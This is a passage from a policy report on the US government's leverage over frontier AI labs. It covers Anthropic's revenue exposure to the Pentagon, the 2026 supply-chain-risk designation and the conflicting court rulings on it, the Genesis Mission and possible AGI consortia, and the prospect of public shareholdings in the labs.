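Lockheed Martin is a demanding standard because it sells almost nothing to ordinary businesses. Boeing, Aschenbrenner's preferred comparison, is also a prime contractor. Its defense division brought in about 36 percent of its revenue in 2024, a year when a strike and quality problems held back airliner deliveries. The table uses that division's sales as a rough estimate of Boeing's government revenue.

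| Government share of revenue | Annual government revenue Anthropic would need | Multiple of the $0.5 billion forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.5 billion | 11 |
| 36% (Boeing's defense division) | $28 billion | 56 |
| 73% (Lockheed Martin) | $134 billion | About 270 |

The last figure is almost twice Lockheed Martin's total sales. It also rises with Anthropic's revenue, which Sacra estimates was running at $80 billion a year by the end of October. At that rate, matching Lockheed Martin's share would take about $215 billion in government revenue. Ramasamy expected public-sector business to reach "multiple billions" within five years, which might bring the company near the 10 percent line if its commercial sales stopped growing today. The share could also rise if commercial revenue collapsed, but that revenue would have to fall by more than 99 percent before half a billion dollars in government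 revenue made up 73 percent of the total.

The Pentagon has more leverage than its direct purchases suggest, because other customers may drop a lab to stay on good terms with the government. In court filings summarized by The Standard, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the company could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and others who depend on the Pentagon. Across the whole business, the government's actions could cost "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026, which would be several percent of revenue, or roughly ten times the direct exposure. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about the dispute, and negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million had run into trouble.

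Anthropic was asking a court for relief at the time and had reason to stress the damage. Its revenue then rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, though it might have risen faster without the dispute. Anthropic also told customers in a public statement that the Pentagon's measure covered only the use of Claude within Pentagon contracts. In its October filing, according to Nolan, the company warned investors of "significant reputational harm" whichever side wins in court. But a prime contractor that lost the Pentagon's favor would hardly expect to more than double its sales in the following quarter.

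### What could still draw the labs in

Triolo's forecast doesn't require the Pentagon to become a lab's main source of income. A lab could accept the clearances, reporting duties and crisis obligations he expects while earning 99 percent of its money elsewhere. It would then have a prime contractor's obligations without depending on Pentagon money the way Lockheed Martin does.

Secrecy is the best reason to expect labs to become more like defense contractors. If a model's most valuable skill is breaking into foreign networks, the government may be the only customer a lab can lawfully and safely supply. Anthropic has already kept Mythos from the general public. As more such models appear, a lab might need permanent staff with security clearances to adapt them, and the classified version could begin to differ from the commercial one. The lab could put that work in a separate company. OpenAI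 signed its 2025 agreement through a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and a unit like that could become a prime contractor in every respect while its parent continued to sell chatbots.

AI labs may come to value guaranteed demand more than they do now. According to Sacra, Anthropic had about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, mostly a bet on future demand for computing power, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. It had $13.8 billion in contracted future revenue, equal to less than two and a half months of sales at the third quarter's pace. Lockheed Martin's contracted future revenue equaled more than two and a half years of sales. If businesses cut their spending on AI, a lab in Anthropic's position would badly want a customer that signs a seven-year contract.

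The government would have to buy an enormous amount to make much difference, since one year of Anthropic's commitments comes close to Lockheed Martin's entire annual sales. Anthropic also isn't short of money at present. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. So the argument from guaranteed demand is a forecast of what would happen after a crash in the AI market.

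Labs need government help with chips, electricity, permits and foreign markets, as Triolo points out, and officials could also ask for military priority in return for that help. But a government that wants more data centers can speed up permits or lease land to any company that builds them, without buying weapons from the company or making it depend on military orders.

### Why commercial labs make reluctant primes

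More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week and more than a billion use Google's Gemini app every month, according to Sacra. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, but about 40 million smaller customers provide 26 percent of its revenue. Labs with this many customers have to consider how military work looks to them and to staff, many of them outside the United States. In 2018, Google let a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage lapse after its employees protested, and it could easily afford to lose the revenue. Google's attitude has since changed, as its 2025 agreement shows, so protest is a weaker barrier than it was. But the commercial business that allowed Google to do without the contract has grown since then.

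Competition among labs also works against the forecast. Prime contractors compete for a new aircraft, but the military then depends on the winner for decades of parts, repairs and upgrades. Language models are easier to replace. The Pentagon had agreements with four labs in 2025, and the commentary in Fortune observed that by mid-March 2026, within weeks of the dispute, OpenAI was already taking Anthropic's place. Some tasks may have been harder to hand over than others, but an air force that fell out with the maker of its fighters would need years to replace them. With this much choice, the Pentagon has little reason to promise any one lab decades of work.

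### When the military needs the lab more

Low revenue dependence does not prove that a lab is independent of the military, or that the military is independent of the lab, though people often treat it as proof of one or the other. The Pentagon could come to rely on a model for planning or cyber operations while paying its developer an amount trivial to the company. The lab could then end the contract and lose only about a day's sales, while the military would lose a capability until it found a substitute.

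Officials acted in early 2026 as if something like this were already true. A few days before the Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act on the company, a step that makes sense only for a supplier the country needs. The department was still pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after the declaration. If the June reports are right, the NSA was using Mythos more than three months after the president told every agency to stop. Some of this dependence may have been temporary, since OpenAI was stepping in by March. It was probably strongest where one lab had a clear technical lead, as Anthropic did in hacking when it introduced Mythos.

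Triolo lists military dependence as one of four triggers for deeper state control. The Cairo Review argues that once frontier models become central to cyber operations or targeting, the state will demand assured access and the right to override the company. The Pentagon can usually get its way with Lockheed Martin by threatening to withhold orders. That threat means very little to a company that gets 0.3 percent of its revenue from the Pentagon, so officials who want a lab to obey have to frighten its other customers or invoke emergency law. The labs' commercial success may therefore make a stable contracting relationship less likely without making government coercion any less likely. It also leaves room for a lab to use the military's dependence to influence the state.

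## Who sets the limits on military use of a private model?

Anthropic's terms for the US military have always prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and fires without a human decision. The Pentagon worked under both limits for about two years, then demanded in fall 2025 that the company drop them. Anthropic refused, and the dispute that followed is the best evidence so far of what the US government can do to a lab that turns it down.

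### From a contract clause to a blacklist

The fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security agencies. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. When Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, officials asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses." In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a similar clause. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two of them.

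Chief executive Dario Amodei defended the limit on autonomous weapons because he thought Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for them, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. He defended the limit on surveillance mainly by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable," but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

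Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Anthropic received the formal designation on March 4. That morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. They did not reach one, and Anthropic sued on March 9.

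Hegseth never carried out the Defense Production Act threat, so no court has ruled on whether the law would allow it. An order to ignore Anthropic's two limits might have been fairly simple to carry out, because the limits existed only in the contract and the company could not technically enforce them on Pentagon systems. Refusals that a model learns in training are harder to override, because the government might have to compel Anthropic's researchers to train a different model. That would be very different from requiring a factory to fill the army's order first.

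### What the designation forbids

Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more often gives the supply-chain label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments. Hegseth applied it to Anthropic under two laws at once. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that each law has its own route to judicial review, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The government took four measures in all, including the two announcements on social media, and they differed greatly in breadth.

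| Measure | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Any use of Anthropic's technology | Federal agencies | Unconstitutional retaliation (August) |
| Hegseth's announcement | Any business with Anthropic, military or not | Every company that does business with the military | Unlawful (August); the government conceded that no statute supported it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | The Pentagon and contractors working on those systems | Unlawful (August) |
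| Designation under section 4713 | Use of Claude by the Pentagon, or by contractors in their Pentagon work | The Pentagon and its contractors | Upheld 2–1 (September); Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The surviving designation doesn't stop an aircraft maker from using Claude in its civilian business, but some contractors may stop anyway. A company that earns billions from the Pentagon may find it cheaper to ban one chatbot than to prove which employees used it for what. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

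### What rivals accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

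Hegseth was trying to isolate Anthropic and Amodei was attacking a competitor, so neither is a neutral source on what OpenAI signed. A technical safeguard can restrict the military as much as a contract clause does, or hardly at all, depending on who is allowed to change it. Hegseth's January order is better evidence of what the Pentagon expects, because it covers every lab that wants a new contract. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court.

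### Why two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures on March 26 while she considered the case, and ruled against most of them on August 27. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. On motive, Lin relied partly on a four-page memo by Michael, the only risk analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that Anthropic had become a greater risk partly because it was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press."

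The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet. Its lawyers argued that it had really acted because Anthropic refused the clause. But they also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, and Lin took this as a concession that signing would not have prevented the government's action.

Lin also found that the facts didn't support the fear of sabotage. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. According to undisputed evidence, the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government's lawyers argued instead that a future model might be sabotaged before delivery. Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert acts by an "adversary," which does not describe a supplier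 that argues openly about terms. She also found that the government had acted without giving Anthropic a chance to respond. She did not order the Pentagon to buy anything, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, handled the other designation. On April 8 the court declined to suspend the designation but agreed that the case needed a quick decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The Pentagon reviewed the designation in early June and kept it, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

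On September 25, 2026, the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. The ruling depends on section 4713, which defines a supply-chain risk to include manipulation by "any person" and does not mention an adversary. The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that a recent dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. It held that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the government's decision afterwards.

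On free speech, the majority drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the argument at length. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and the Pentagon still signed the 2025 agreement with it. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the dangers of AI weapons in January 2026. Officials acted only when he refused the clause, so the majority decided that the refusal was the cause.

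Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorize the Pentagon's action. She did not address the question of speech. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The courts disagreed partly because they were not reviewing the same actions. Lin was judging Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic as well as the narrower designation, and that ban is hard to explain as a precaution against faulty software. The majority's timeline explains well why the Pentagon stopped wanting Claude, but its evidence of risk is weaker. In the one refusal that the California ruling describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude rather than the government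 version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The dispute about the overseas operation began when an Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude while talking to a software vendor. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Rao said at the hearing that Claude is "a fundamental black box," but signing the clause would not have made it more predictable. Every other frontier model is also a black box, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology is no riskier in this respect than its competitors'.

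On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

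### Should a vendor have a veto?

The government's argument starts with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the laws of war and surveillance, but the public has no vote on Anthropic's usage policy. If every supplier could add its own limits, the same lawful mission might be allowed on one company's software and forbidden on another's, and those limits could change when a company hired a new chief executive. Commanders would also have to interpret contract language during combat. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who also filed a brief for the government, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) to a "mission-critical" supplier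 keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's side can answer that a seller who states its terms before the sale takes no power from an elected government, because the government can decline and buy from someone else. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company also knows more than its customer about how Claude fails. If officials may label a company a security risk for refusing a contract clause, companies negotiating with the government no longer have a real choice about what they sell.

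The veto objection is stronger against Anthropic's limit on surveillance than against its limit on autonomous weapons. The weapons limit rests mainly on a judgment about reliability, which the Pentagon could test, and the limit should lapse as models improve. The surveillance limit rests more on Anthropic's view that the law is out of date, which in a democracy is normally for Congress to decide. Still, a company can refuse to take part in something lawful without preventing it. Thayer himself accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. They disagree about whether the government may do more than stop doing business with the company.

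The military can take its business elsewhere only while another lab sells a comparable model. If none did, a lab's refusal to allow a particular use would amount to a veto, even if no one intended it as one.

### How the forecasts fare

Anthropic's refusal fits its small dependence on Pentagon money, since a prime contractor would probably have signed by the deadline. Yet the relationship did not end, and months after the president's order, the government's own lawyers argued that agencies had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts. The contractor forecast may fit the rest of the industry better if other labs accept the Pentagon's standard clause and let the law set the limits.

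Forecasts of nationalization fit worse. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic's service but chose to expel the company instead. Anthropic kept its weights, its leadership and its two limits, so the government was left with less say over Claude than it had as a customer. The government used plenty of coercion without taking ownership, as Cheng and Katzke's soft nationalization predicts, but they expected coercion to increase the state's control.

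Arm's-length regulation explains the role of the courts, which made the government defend its actions and struck down the broadest of them. It doesn't explain the actions themselves, which singled out one company rather than applying general rules to all. If the September ruling stands, any lab that sells to the Pentagon or its contractors will have to negotiate knowing that it could be singled out too.

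Anthropic's survival is weaker evidence of independence than its soaring revenue makes it seem. Hegseth's ban on all business with the company was in force for only 27 days before Lin blocked it, and she cautioned that growth after her order shows little about what the full measures would have done. Read literally, the ban would have stopped Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military, from renting computers to Anthropic. The narrower designation was in effect from March onward, so Anthropic has shown that it can do without the Pentagon's business, but it has not had to do without every company that wants that business.

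## Could a public-private consortium develop AGI at national laboratories?

A public-private consortium could give the government a vote on what an AI company builds. No official had such a vote during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, when the Pentagon could buy from the company, stop buying or punish it. The Energy Department's national laboratories are an obvious place for a consortium because they already have supercomputers, guarded sites and scientists with security clearances. The consortium could be a laboratory that a company runs for the government, a joint company with government directors, or a private data center on federal land.

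### A laboratory, a joint company or a lease

The Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the state owns the land, buildings and equipment, while a university or company employs the scientists and manages their work. The department sets the mission, pays the costs, and can choose another contractor when the contract ends. A commercial company can run a laboratory alongside its main business. In 1949 President Truman asked AT&T, then the national telephone monopoly, to run Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and the company did so without profit until 1993.

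A frontier lab could run an AGI laboratory under contract, as contractors run the weapons laboratories. The government would own the computers and probably the weights. When the Department of Energy replaces the contractor at a weapons laboratory, most of the staff stay and work for the new one. But AI researchers on loan from OpenAI or Anthropic could return to their old jobs and take the know-how for the next model with them.

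The labs and the government would contribute money, chips or staff to a joint company and choose directors for its board. The company would own the weights, and the board would decide what to train and release.

When a private data center is built on federal land, the government and the developer share much less. The government is the landlord, and the developer finds the money, electricity and customers. Officials can write security standards or reserved computing time into the lease. Without such conditions, the government has little more say over the models inside than any landlord has over a tenant's business.

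### What three seats on a board can decide

The best American example of a joint company is the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, which Congress created in 1962. The government controlled the rockets, AT&T had much of the technology, and many members of Congress didn't want AT&T to dominate satellite communications as well. Congress compromised on a private, profit-seeking company with fifteen directors. The president named three, subject to Senate approval, telephone and telegraph companies that owned shares elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. No single telephone or telegraph company could vote for more than three candidates, which stopped AT&T, the largest shareholder, from filling all six of the industry's seats.

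The president's three directors would hold 20 percent of the votes on the fifteen-member board, but their power would depend on how the other twelve directors split. With everyone present, a majority needs eight votes. Voting together, the three could settle a 6–6 split or turn a 7–5 majority into an 8–7 defeat, but they could not change the result once eight of the other directors agreed. Nor could they on their own block a motion that needed a two-thirds majority, since that would take six votes.

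Suppose an AGI company had the same board, with six directors from the labs, six from outside investors and three from the government. If the labs wanted to delay a model for more testing and the investors wanted to release it for the revenue, the government's directors would decide, giving them as much power as either larger group. But if the labs and investors both wanted to release a model that officials considered dangerous, they would outvote the government 12–3.

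Board seats would also help officials, who now learn about a model shortly before its release, because directors see a company's plans and budgets before it acts on them and can question its managers. But directors owe loyalty to the company, and the 1962 act didn't specify what the three directors appointed by the president should do if the company's interests conflicted with his policy.

The government controlled Comsat mostly from outside its board. The Federal Communications Commission regulated its rates and had to approve its borrowing, NASA launched its satellites for a fee, and the president supervised its dealings with foreign governments. If officials wanted to be able to stop a joint AGI company, they would need similar rules or a veto over specific decisions, such as releasing model weights.

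### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on November 24, 2025, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. He compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), is about using AI for science and doesn't mention AGI.

Trump directed the energy secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform. It is supposed to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services with government datasets, simulation tools and robotic laboratories. It will also include AI agents that test hypotheses, as well as foundation models for individual scientific fields (large models that users can adapt to particular tasks). The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges, in areas such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270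 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them.

The energy secretary runs the mission within the department, and the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. Companies take part through research agreements, under rules on security, vetting and intellectual property. The order doesn't establish a joint board, so companies can't vote on the mission's priorities. It also doesn't give the government voting rights in the companies.

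In December 2025, 24 organizations signed memorandums of understanding with the Department of Energy (*Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. The department launched the Genesis Mission Consortium two months later. By July 2026, the consortium's members included all 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organizations (Department of Energy, 2026).

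The consortium is much looser than its name suggests. The research institute RTI International administers it through TechWerx, an innovation hub that RTI manages for the Department of Energy. The department describes the consortium as a "single, coordinated access point" to members and their resources. Its working groups cover AI models, data standards, computing and robotics, and the department has since added workforce training. Its other jobs, listed in slides from the Department of Energy (2026), include finding partners for members, advertising grants and holding an annual meeting. RTI expects members to work together "under future project agreements," so joining doesn't by itself oblige a company to share a model or any research.

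Companies have nevertheless made large pledges. In October 2026, eleven partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, as Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*. Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and the other eight, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million. The total equals about 13 days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Credits may also cost a supplier less than their face value, especially if it has spare capacity.

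The federal contribution is also small by frontier AI standards. Washenko (2026) reported in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* that several agencies were contributing to a $5 billion plan. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases for a single year are about fourteen times as large.

### What the projects do

Genesis had 297 projects in its first year, and most of them apply AI to a specific scientific problem. The Department of Energy chose 278 of them in July, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four (*Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to build nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

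In October the Department of Energy gave 12 projects a total of $159 million for a second phase. Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a computer simulation of its fusion device, the Fermilab physics laboratory will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold, and a San Diego team will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. The awards average about $13 million, a sixth of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) calls the projects' tools "Super Intelligence," which has been the government's term for AI in general since September and doesn't mean that the projects are trying to build a system smarter than humans.

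The terms of these projects offer a preview of how the government and companies might divide a more powerful model. In July the department posted templates for partners to adapt, the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026). Each partner owns what it develops alone, and partners share ownership of what they develop together. If they adapt an existing foundation model, they can choose among three arrangements:

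- The partner that adapts the model owns the new weights, subject to the original model's license.
- Both partners own the new weights.
- The national laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the company owns the weights for the particular task.

The government keeps a free license to use copyrighted work from the project. A model that a company brings to the project still belongs to the company, and the laboratory may use it only for the project unless the company grants a separate license. If OpenAI lent a frontier model on these terms, the government could use it temporarily but would not possess it.

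For two years after a project ends, the templates also require partners to get the department's approval before sharing unpublished data or intellectual property with foreign-controlled organizations. The restriction has no end date for organizations controlled by China, Russia and a few other countries. Both rules exempt free releases to the general public, so partners could publish a model's weights for anyone to download, subject to export and safety rules. But they would need permission to license the same model privately to a British company.

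If a model could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, the partners must test it for dangerous uses themselves before release, without an outside regulator or a joint board. The partners must deliver clean scientific data and models that perform a specified function, although the templates' statement of purpose mentions "self-improving AI models," which sounds like a description of an AGI project.

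### Japan and the first year

Japan became the first foreign partner in June 2026. Each country plans to invest $500 million over five years, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*. Eleven joint teams from twelve American national laboratories and twelve Japanese research institutions will work on subjects such as fusion, quantum computing and automated laboratories. They will have access to both countries' supercomputers, including Japan's Fugaku.

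Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. After its first year, he described his vision for an "Internet of Science" to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* and disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. Building a network for scientists is a very different goal from having one team build AGI. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil said that for the mission to last, Congress needed to provide more money for scientific research and pass a bipartisan law making the mission permanent. Critics replied that its goals were hard to reconcile with the administration's cuts to science agencies. Without such a law, a later president could end the mission by revoking the order.

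### Data centers on federal land

In 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for private AI data centers: Paducah in Kentucky, Savannah River in South Carolina, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the Idaho National Laboratory. The largest plan so far is for Paducah, where the government used to enrich uranium. Tamborrino put the investment there at $100 billion, twenty times the Genesis plan (*$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*, 2026). The department forecasts about 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones at the site (*Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access*, 2026).

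At Savannah River, officials chose the engineering contractor Amentum in July 2026 to negotiate a phased lease. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) reported that the data center would have two gigawatts of on-site generating capacity, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. At Oak Ridge, by contrast, the department asked developers for proposals but was not accepting them by late August and had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio, Pounds reported in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

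The announcements emphasize power, investment and jobs, as a landlord developing a site usually would, so they are weak evidence that the government plans to control AI models. Still, a developer can't easily move a $100 billion campus, which will give the government some leverage if it later wants stronger security or priority in an emergency. If it wanted to bring several labs together, it would also have powered sites on its own land.

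### Is Genesis the start of an AGI consortium?

Genesis lacks most of what would make it a consortium for building AGI.

| | A consortium building AGI | Genesis in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the frontier models? | The joint body | Each lab separately |
| Who holds their weights? | The joint body, at shared secure sites | The lab that trained the model |
| Does the government have a vote? | Yes, on the joint board | Not in the labs; it chooses which projects to fund |
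| Do companies pool their research? | Yes, including training methods | Only what they agree to share in a project |
| Who has release authority? | The joint board | The lab for its own models, the partners for a project's models |

The department gives researchers access to advanced models "made available through industry partners," so Genesis mostly distributes the AI labs' technology to scientists. Scientists at the national laboratories also build some models themselves. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports $320 million in early awards, mostly to national laboratories, including $30 million to Argonne. In August 2026, the department also launched a Genesis Open Models Initiative, listed on its overview page, *The Genesis Mission* (2025). Open models can be very useful to science, but a government that expected Genesis to produce a decisive military advantage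 would presumably want to keep the weights secret.

The better argument for treating Genesis as the start of a larger project is that it could shorten the preparations. Its members already have legal templates for dividing model weights, and companies and laboratories are getting used to working together. The department also plans, in partnership with Oracle and Nvidia, to build a machine at Argonne called Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, Solstice would perform 10²⁰ and would take 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days, to reach the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Leading models probably need far more than that now, but the government would have enough computing power to train a large model itself.

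A consortium would still need people who know how to build AGI, and they mostly work for private AI labs. Genesis could become an AGI consortium if those labs sent their best researchers and training methods to a shared project. Until then, it would more naturally grow into a larger scientific program that buys or borrows commercial models.

### Proposals for an AGI project

Belfield's proposal goes much further than Genesis: an American-led partnership with allies that would start as a pilot and grow until it absorbed every frontier project. Starting small would let members test the security and voting rules before they gave up their own projects. Once the pilot worked, the hard part would be getting the remaining labs to stop training frontier models on their own.

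The partnership with Japan is still far from an allied partnership to build AGI. The two governments spend a combined $200 million a year on it, a tiny fraction of what Belfield expected frontier training to need by 2030. The Genesis templates also bar foreign companies and governments from funded projects unless the department grants a waiver. An allied partnership would have to reverse that rule, because allies that helped pay for a model would expect to use it at once, and probably to have a say in its release.

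Hastings-Woodhouse focuses more on how a centralized project could avoid a disaster. She designed her reporting rules and expert approval board for a project under direct government control, but a consortium could adopt most of them. The board would protect the public more than Comsat's three directors could, because it could refuse permission even if every company in the project wanted to go ahead.

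The board's members would need some independence from the president as well as from the labs. If the president could dismiss them whenever they said no, the board would slow down the engineers without restraining the person with the most power over the project.

### Concentrated power and antitrust law

Competition among labs is an important check on both companies and the government, and a single project would remove much of it. The Pentagon could turn to OpenAI when Anthropic refused its terms, and a researcher who distrusts one lab can now move to another. Barnett and Scher warned of authoritarian rule if a state had sole control of the most powerful AI. Allied governments with real votes might restrain Washington, but the computers would still be on American territory, and the United States could lock its partners out in a crisis.

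A merger of the leading labs would also raise antitrust problems. American law gives research joint ventures some protection from antitrust rules but doesn't exempt them. The Defense Production Act offers companies a legal defense when they cooperate under a government-approved voluntary agreement. That defense might cover shared security work. A permanent company that combined OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would probably need its own act of Congress, as Comsat did.

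AT&T's experience suggests that joining a consortium could also make AGI labs hard to regulate, because one part of the government would depend on them while another tried to restrain them. In 1949, the year AT&T began managing Sandia, the Justice Department sued to separate the company from its manufacturing arm. Pentagon officials later argued that a breakup would harm defense work, and the 1956 settlement left the company intact.

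### Slow administration and unwilling firms

Government rules could slow a consortium down or keep out the people it most needs. Under the Genesis templates, partners must do all their work in the United States unless an official grants a waiver. This could exclude many researchers at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Projects also face a decision after six months on whether to continue, and new lead researchers need approval before they can take part. These rules are reasonable for public spending, but if algorithms still improve as quickly as they did through 2023, the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months. A project that spent eight months on contracts and vetting could lose much of its lead.

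But mixed governance can move quickly. Comsat launched its first commercial satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965, less than three years after Congress created the company. Comsat had one fairly clear task, and NASA and AT&T had already tested the technology, whereas AGI researchers still disagree about which methods will work.

The AI labs' unwillingness is a bigger obstacle. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers were losing their market to Japanese competitors, so they joined Sematech, a consortium that received about $100 million a year from the Pentagon. Members were still reluctant to share their most valuable manufacturing secrets, and Sematech turned to improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. AI labs might similarly agree to share safety tests, security services or power plants while keeping their training methods to themselves.

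Frontier labs also have less reason to join than the chipmakers did. Their revenue is growing quickly, investors are giving them enormous sums, and each has a chance of winning the race alone. A crash in AI investment could make them want public money, and a frightening accident could persuade them that racing is too dangerous. Otherwise, the government would probably have to force them together, as the president does in *AI 2027*. The consortium would then begin as something close to nationalization, even though the companies might have seats on its board. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed avoiding a merger by letting governments and the public invest in a leading lab.

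## Would government shareholdings give the state control?

Letting the government invest in AI labs would be much easier than merging the labs, but shareholders often have little say over the companies they own. Their power depends on how many votes their shares carry and what the company's charter lets shareholders decide. In 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI all showed interest in public shareholdings in the labs. Depending on the terms, the government could get anywhere from none of the votes to half of them.

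### Stakes, vetoes and full ownership

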